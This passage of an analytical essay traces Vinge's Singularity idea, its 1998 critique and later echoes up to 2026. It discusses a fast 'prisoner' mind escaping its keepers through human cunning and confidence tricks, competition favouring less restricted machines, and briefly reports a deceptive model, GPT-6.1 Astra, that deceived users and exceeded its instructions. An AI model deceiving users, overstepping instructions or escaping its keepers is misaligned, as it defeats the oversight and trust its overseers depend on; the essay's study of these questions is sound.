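Drexler's other method was to build the limits into the machine. Vinge compared this to Isaac Asimov's Laws, the rules that keep the robots in Asimov's fiction from harming people. He found the dream of such a machine wonderful. A willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. People would live among benevolent gods in a universe they never really understood, and Vinge added that he might wish to become one of those gods himself.

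Vinge did not think safety rules built into a machine would last, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and human competition would favour the more dangerous machines. This applies his argument against prevention to a single design choice. The argument holds only if safety reduces ability and the people choosing between machines care more about ability than about risk.

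Safety and usefulness often conflict, as when a machine takes longer to finish because it waits for human approval at every step. But GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have bothered customers as well as safety researchers, because an assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad assistant. To that extent, competition favours the safer machine. Vinge's reply is more convincing where a rule stops the machine from doing something its owner wants, especially if other people would suffer the consequences.

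### Whose purposes it would serve

Both of Vinge's replies are most worrying if the machine has purposes its makers do not share. He more or less assumed that it would when he wrote that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a different answer in 1998, in the discussion of the singularity that Robin Hanson organised. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences and so should be able to influence their values. Unless the makers made a serious mistake, a superintelligence would share their values. It would not revolt in favour of some worthier goal once it was intelligent enough, he argued, because that tendency is at most a feature of human psychology. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, and found this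 implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

This is a strong answer to the comparison with rabbits, which had no part in designing people. It also removes the prisoner's motive, since a mind that shares its keepers' aims has no reason to trick them. But much depends on how easily developers can avoid a serious mistake. OpenAI ended up with a deceptive model without anyone there having to want one. A mistake could also be permanent if, as Bostrom thought, a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values, good or bad. And if developers are racing each other, as Vinge expected, they have less time to find their mistakes.

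Even if Bostrom's answer works, a machine that shares its makers' values might be dangerous to everyone else.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

The fast prisoner is an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a human one. Strong superhumanity would be better in kind. To explain the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living." At the prisoner's speed, the thousand years would pass in less than nine hours, presumably without producing any such insight. The outcome might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

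The dog example raises some doubt about the prisoner argument. If speed alone cannot give a dog human insight, it cannot give a human mind superhuman insight either, so the prisoner must escape by ordinary human cunning. That may well be enough against human keepers, since people fall for confidence tricks that take much less than a year to prepare. The keepers would be worse off against a strongly superhuman mind, because they might be unable to judge its advice at all.

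Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the Singularity. He expected a strongly superhuman mind to resemble AI researcher Marvin Minsky's "Society of Mind", in which many simpler agents together produce intelligence. By 1998 he found a more modest version increasingly plausible. The self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by a vast amount of coordination beneath its awareness.

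### Life in the Post-Human era

Vinge wrote that the Post-Human era could be "pretty bad". He mentioned extinction first, and cited Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that governments with such powerful tools might simply decide they no longer needed citizens. But he did not think extinction was necessarily the scariest outcome.

Vinge worried about what would happen to minds of roughly human ability. They would still have plenty of work, inside autonomous devices or in the lower functions of larger minds. Some might only process signals, and would be more like whales than humans. Others might be very human-like, but so single-mindedly dedicated to their task that in the 1990s they would have been in a mental hospital. Perhaps none would be flesh and blood, but they could be the closest thing left to human beings. If these minds could suffer, a world full of them might be worse than one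 with no minds.

At the other extreme, he asked what people would want if they could design the Singularity themselves. He answered that humans should become their own successors, with their memory of where they came from tempering any injustice. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. People might live as long as they could make the universe last.

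Even this future troubled him. An immortal mind would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself like a tape loop, and eventually it might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. Minds joined by very fast networks could also copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Survival would then lose its familiar meaning. For example, if two people merged and the result remembered both lives, it would be unclear whether either of them had died.

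Vinge took a more hopeful view of merging in a short piece for a 1996 science-fiction convention. He thought people fear the Post-Human era because they reason from how humans treat animals. He preferred to compare it with bacteria, which swap genes so freely that useful solutions survive even when the bacteria that evolved them die out, and with business corporations, which also compete mainly over knowledge. Superhuman minds might combine for a hard problem and later split into smaller souls, some "perhaps of merely human size", while the losers of any competition continued to take part. But a company can lose its name and most of its staff in a takeover even if its knowledge survives, and Vinge gave no strong reason to expect minds to fare better.

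Vinge turned to a "Meta-Golden Rule" for guidance on how the strong should treat the weak. He attributed it to Good and paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find the source, and he asked readers for help. Most of his friends did not believe in the rule, because it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it. Under the ordinary Golden Rule, people who are treated well can return the favor. A rabbit can do nothing for the person who spares it, and a superior mind need not care how that person treated rabbits. Vinge still found some hope in the rule, because if people managed to follow it, that would at least suggest such kindness was possible in this universe.

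Vinge ended by doubting that the new era would fit "the classical frame of good and evil". He argued that this frame depends on isolated, unchanging minds that communicate slowly, and that the Post-Human era would have few of those. He thought some notions of ethics would still apply, and saw hints of them in Good's rule and perhaps in rules that distinguish one self from another by the speed of the connection between them.

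The reasoning is persuasive for ideas that depend on separate selves, such as property, promises and punishment. It is weaker for suffering, which would be bad for a mind whether or not it had clear boundaries. Vinge needed some standard of this kind himself. He thought the Singularity was inevitable, but he compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions so that events unfolded in ways "less inimical than others". That advice makes sense only if people can already judge some Post-Human futures to be better than others.

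## How the essay spread and was received, 1993 to 2026

VISION-21 was held on 30 and 31 March 1993, and NASA printed Vinge's essay in the proceedings. *Models of Technological Singularity* (Sandberg 2013) cites the volume as CP-10129. NASA conference volumes have few readers, but Vinge had attached a notice that let anyone reproduce the essay for noncommercial purposes, provided they copied all of it, including the notice. One such copy, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, mentions a slightly changed version in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with roots in the Californian counterculture.

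Free copying suited the early web. The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg kept a list of links called *The Singularity* on the Transhuman Page, and it linked to two separate postings of an article by Vinge. In his bibliography, Vinge relayed reports of translations into Belarusian and Punjabi. A web-hosting site and a discount-code site published them, so the translators may have wanted a link from a university page more than they wanted readers.

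The 1995 *Wired* interview brought the idea, in its strongest form, to a much larger audience. Vinge told Kelly that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point". Kelly had described a singularity as the point where a function goes infinite, and Vinge did not correct him, but in 1998 Vinge had to deny it to three different people.

### The word in science fiction and futurism

People were making fun of the Singularity within about a year of the symposium. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the Spring 1994 issue of the magazine *Science Fiction Eye*, which described enthusiasm for it as an illness whose sufferers talked excitedly about how pointless it was to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. A speaker in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996) vowed that people would control the Singularity as they had learned to control fire.

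In 1997 the Australian writer Damien Broderick published a book about the idea, *The Spike*, named after the shape of a graph of accelerating progress. He expected the upheaval around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2030, the latest date in Vinge's range. Broderick also reported that Vinge had told an audience about a "2014 Club" of fans, who had settled on 13 May of that year as the date.

By then the word was used mainly by transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits with technology, and especially by a group of them called the Extropians. Sandberg noted on his page that they had "no clear definition" of it. Most meant a time of change too fast to imagine from the present. The Extropians' FAQ defined it as the moment when technology develops fastest, which implies a later slowdown that Vinge had not predicted.

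### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. Anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

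Good, Drexler, Minsky, Moravec and Stent were invited, but none contributed a comment. The commenters were mostly science-fiction writers and transhumanists, so the discussion shows what sympathetic readers doubted but is little evidence of what AI researchers thought. When More and Vita-More reprinted the essay in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), they included eight of the thirteen comments, leaving out those by Gregory Benford, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

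Hanson's own comment challenged the link between faster minds and faster progress. He asked readers to imagine an engineer that takes a year to make itself 1% smarter, then repeats the task. If the task stays equally hard, each round takes slightly less time than the last, and the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite after 101 years. But if each round is 1% harder than the last, the engineer improves by a steady 1% a year.

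Hanson thought the second case was closer to experience, because people make the easiest improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen steadily over the century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because chips had become harder to design. He also argued that a one-time improvement in thinking speed would raise economic output once, with no lasting increase in the growth rate.

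The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", arguing that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He also pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. His first argument is much stronger, because it applies however clever the machine is. The second is weaker because scientists cannot copy a brain, or rewrite it and test the result, as programmers can with software.

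Alexander Chislenko, another transhumanist, distrusted extrapolating from growth curves. He argued that forecasters had been excited in turn by population, energy use, space travel and computing, and tended to pick whatever was about to peak. He remembered working out how soon his son would be as tall as a giraffe if the boy kept doubling in height every five years. Vinge agreed that forecasters tended to do this, but thought computing was a special case because there was a plausible connection between powerful hardware and superhuman intelligence.

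**Unpredictability.** Bostrom, whose comment is in the 2013 reprint, complained that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things:

- *Verticality*: technological development becomes extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence*: people create superhuman artificial intelligence.
- *Unpredictability*: there is a point beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

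He thought Vinge believed all three but had not made clear which of them belonged to the definition, so it was unclear whether it would count as a singularity if the first two came true and the third did not.

Bostrom doubted the third and thought it created "a mental block". On this view, knowledge about the future is impossible to get, not just scarce. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to steer events, since they could not tell which actions would help. The objection applies directly to Vinge, who had urged people to set good initial conditions.

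Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He therefore rejected Vinge's suggestion in *Wired* that other civilisations might exist but be too strange to interact with. His prediction is less certain than he made it sound, because it assumes the superintelligence would want to expand. It is more likely to hold if there are many superintelligences, since only one would need to want this.

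The physicist Michael Nielsen argued, more modestly, that a prediction does not have to be certain. Nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but people could still give it a high probability. Physics and mathematics also rule some things out for any mind, such as signalling faster than light or perfectly copying an unknown quantum state.

Much of the disagreement was about Vinge's comparison of people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, but people can, so someone could explain a stranger kind of mind to them, at least in outline. On the email list, the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it flies away when a large animal approaches. By the same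 reasoning, people might learn the few facts about posthumans that matter most to them, while missing nearly everything else.

**Faith and fatalism.** The novelist David Brin placed the Singularity in a long line of hopes for transcendence. People had once looked to prayer and moral discipline, and later to Marxism, Freud, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. Such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society. Brin nonetheless thought a singularity highly likely, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", though this is a reason to want a singularity rather than to expect one.

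Broderick's comment quotes a warning about fatalism from Sandberg, whose own comment was about whether new technology spreads quickly enough to stop a small group from pulling far ahead. In the quoted passage, Sandberg called the idea of becoming something unknowable the most dangerous version of the singularity. He said discussions of it tend to end with the remark that nobody can predict what comes afterwards, much as believers end theirs with the will of God, and that people then feel helpless before a destiny they could have influenced. Hanson had noticed Vinge's fans telling others off for even trying to analyse the future, and asked Vinge to rebuke them.

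Vinge took this well. He told Brin that he had probably come to the subject in the hope that logic and technology would "fit some kind of inner needs". Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was both good and unavoidable, and Vinge wanted to agree. But he noticed that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

### Vinge's retreat and Hanson's surrender

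In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the stronger claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he admitted he had no decisive argument for it. He didn't issue the rebuke Hanson wanted. He said he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the change came slowly, such speculation was a matter of life and death.

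In a post on 7 September, Hanson accepted the new wording and turned to timing. Most people would grant that humanity's descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, he wrote, but Vinge thought it would take only a few years once superhuman AI arrived. Hanson read Vinge as saying that progress speeds up with processor speed. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth.

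Finney answered that computers still supplied too small a share of the world's thinking to show up in the figures. This is a good reply to the second problem, and it can be tested, because growth should pick up once machines do most of the thinking. Hanson conceded that this view of growth was plausible. But he estimated that it might mean a doubling every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

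Vinge repeated his two points rather than take up the challenge. He ranked a very sudden takeoff through many small networked processors as the first possible outcome, and a failure to manage complex software, which would mean no Singularity, as the second. Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle" on 16 September. He said he had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and analysis in mind, but that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans.

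This is fair to the two points, which few of the commentators would have disputed, but less fair to the essay as a whole, which also gives a date window and argues for a runaway. Both claims are specific enough to be wrong, and Hanson's main complaint was that Vinge would not defend them.

The retreat did not last either. In a 2007 talk, Vinge said that events after the Singularity were as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm".

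### Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the competing meanings

In a 2004 talk described in the Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*, the novelist Bruce Sterling treated Vinge's idea as both a real threat and a fantasy that needed debunking. Vinge had expected a "glut of technical riches" if superhuman minds did not emerge, and Sterling thought this was a great description of the present.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word "Singularity" famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated exponential trends in computing, gene sequencing and brain scanning to reach a date of 2045. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, gives that date in its entry on the term. Kurzweil expected machines to reach the human level by 2029, but he reserved the word for a later stage, when the machine intelligence produced in one year would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence in 2005.

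Vinge expected superhuman minds soon after machines equalled people, so by his definition Kurzweil was predicting a Singularity in about 2030, within the period Vinge had predicted. The two men disagreed more about what would follow. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or more. In his 2005 talk, he listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoffs. A soft takeoff leaves time for planning, and Kurzweil readily described the world after the Singularity.

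Kurzweil's version largely replaced Vinge's in the press. In April 2011 a writer in *The New Yorker* credited the phrase "the Singularity" to Kurzweil and took it to mean the moment when AI became at least as strong as humankind.

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) objected that people were confusing three different ideas, each of which has a mild form and a strong one. Supporters of "accelerating change", such as Kurzweil, hold that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict when its milestones will arrive. In the strong form of Vinge's "event horizon", the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. The third idea is Good's "intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky also supported. In its strong form, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size.

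The mild forms support one another, but the strong forms conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. An event horizon would make it impossible to know what those computers will be like, and an intelligence explosion would make the prediction wrong, because progress would be faster than Moore's law predicts.

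Vinge's essay has elements of all three, but it mostly avoids this contradiction. He used the hardware curve only to date the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and did not extend it past that point. One conflict remains, because he called the world after that point unknowable but said a good deal about it in his warnings.

### Early AI safety organisations

In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that reading Vinge's "True Names" had shown him how he would spend the rest of his life. In the same discussion, More doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. His attempt to answer it grew into *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a document about designing an AI that improves itself.

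In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, one of the first organisations to work on AI safety. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Goertzel 2015). Safety was not his original motive. In 1998 he wrote that he would side with the Singularity against humanity if he had to choose, and that giving an AI arbitrary goals was a hideously bad idea. He later changed his mind.

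The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces Bostrom's interest to the 1990s, when he joined the transhumanists. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg also worked. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the singularity idea became widely popular with Vinge's "seminal essay", but he stopped using the word because people had used it in too many senses. Safety researchers kept Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and the problem of control, but mostly did without Vinge's idea of a horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted.

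### If the Singularity did not happen

Vinge increasingly presented the Singularity as one scenario among several. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he put it third, after futures in which hardware progress slowed or stopped. On 15 February 2007 he gave a talk to the Long Now Foundation on what to expect if the Singularity never came, in which he imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where it was.

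Vinge had a practical reason for the exercise. Long-term planning was almost pointless if the Singularity was coming, but plans for more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal if it was not. He described three long futures, using graphs of technology against population with no axis for time:

- *A return to MADness*: the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War comes back, and a single bad afternoon destroys civilisation.
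- *The Golden Age*: population falls peacefully, living standards rise everywhere, and humanity has thousands of years to experiment safely.
- *The Wheel of Time*: disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down, and it recovers each time.

He found the third much more plausible than the second. Nobody knew how deep such collapses would go or how long recovery would take, and humanity had only one history to learn from. Vinge therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which could survive a disaster here and learn from one another's mistakes. Launches then cost $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, and the settlements would require cutting that to a tenth or less. He also recommended research into longer lives, since people who expected to be alive in 500 years would take the distant future seriously.

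Vinge died in March 2024, with six years of his date window left.

### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. The speech, which Clark (2026) published in *Import AI 477*, quotes Vinge's essay on how progress would speed up and existing models would fail. Clark cited evidence from software, mathematics, biology and robotics. He said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, and that AI had supplied core insights in solving long-standing mathematical problems.

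Clark used the word for a period in which AI speeds up science and technology until people struggle to keep up. This meaning is closer to Ulam's sentence of 1958 than to Vinge's definition. The passage Clark quoted begins "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", but most of his examples show people using AI to make progress. The mathematical examples come closest to meeting Vinge's condition, because AI produced some of the decisive ideas.

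He called the speech "Inside the Event Horizon", but in it he forecast faster science, great wealth and possibly great peril, and asked his listeners to prepare. Someone who believed in a literal horizon, beyond which nothing can be foreseen, could not make such forecasts. The speech fits Vinge's milder wording of 1998, in which the future is harder to understand but not impossible to foresee.

Sam Altman of OpenAI had already written in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "the takeoff has started". He expected the change to come gradually and to feel manageable to people living through it. Vinge had hoped for such a soft takeoff but thought it less likely. Altman and Clark both help to run companies that sell the technology, which is a reason to treat their choice of word with caution. Clark acknowledged this difficulty, describing himself as both a narrator of AI's progress and one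 of the people causing it.

Clark's speech also contains the best argument against his conclusion. He said that for half a century countries had employed more and more researchers while each one achieved less, as though ideas were getting harder to find. Hanson had made a similar point about chip designers in 1998. For science as a whole to accelerate, AI has to add to research faster than the remaining problems get harder. It has plainly done so in programming and parts of mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer immediately. A drug trial still takes years, and Clark presented the acceleration of science as a whole as something he expected but could not yet measure.
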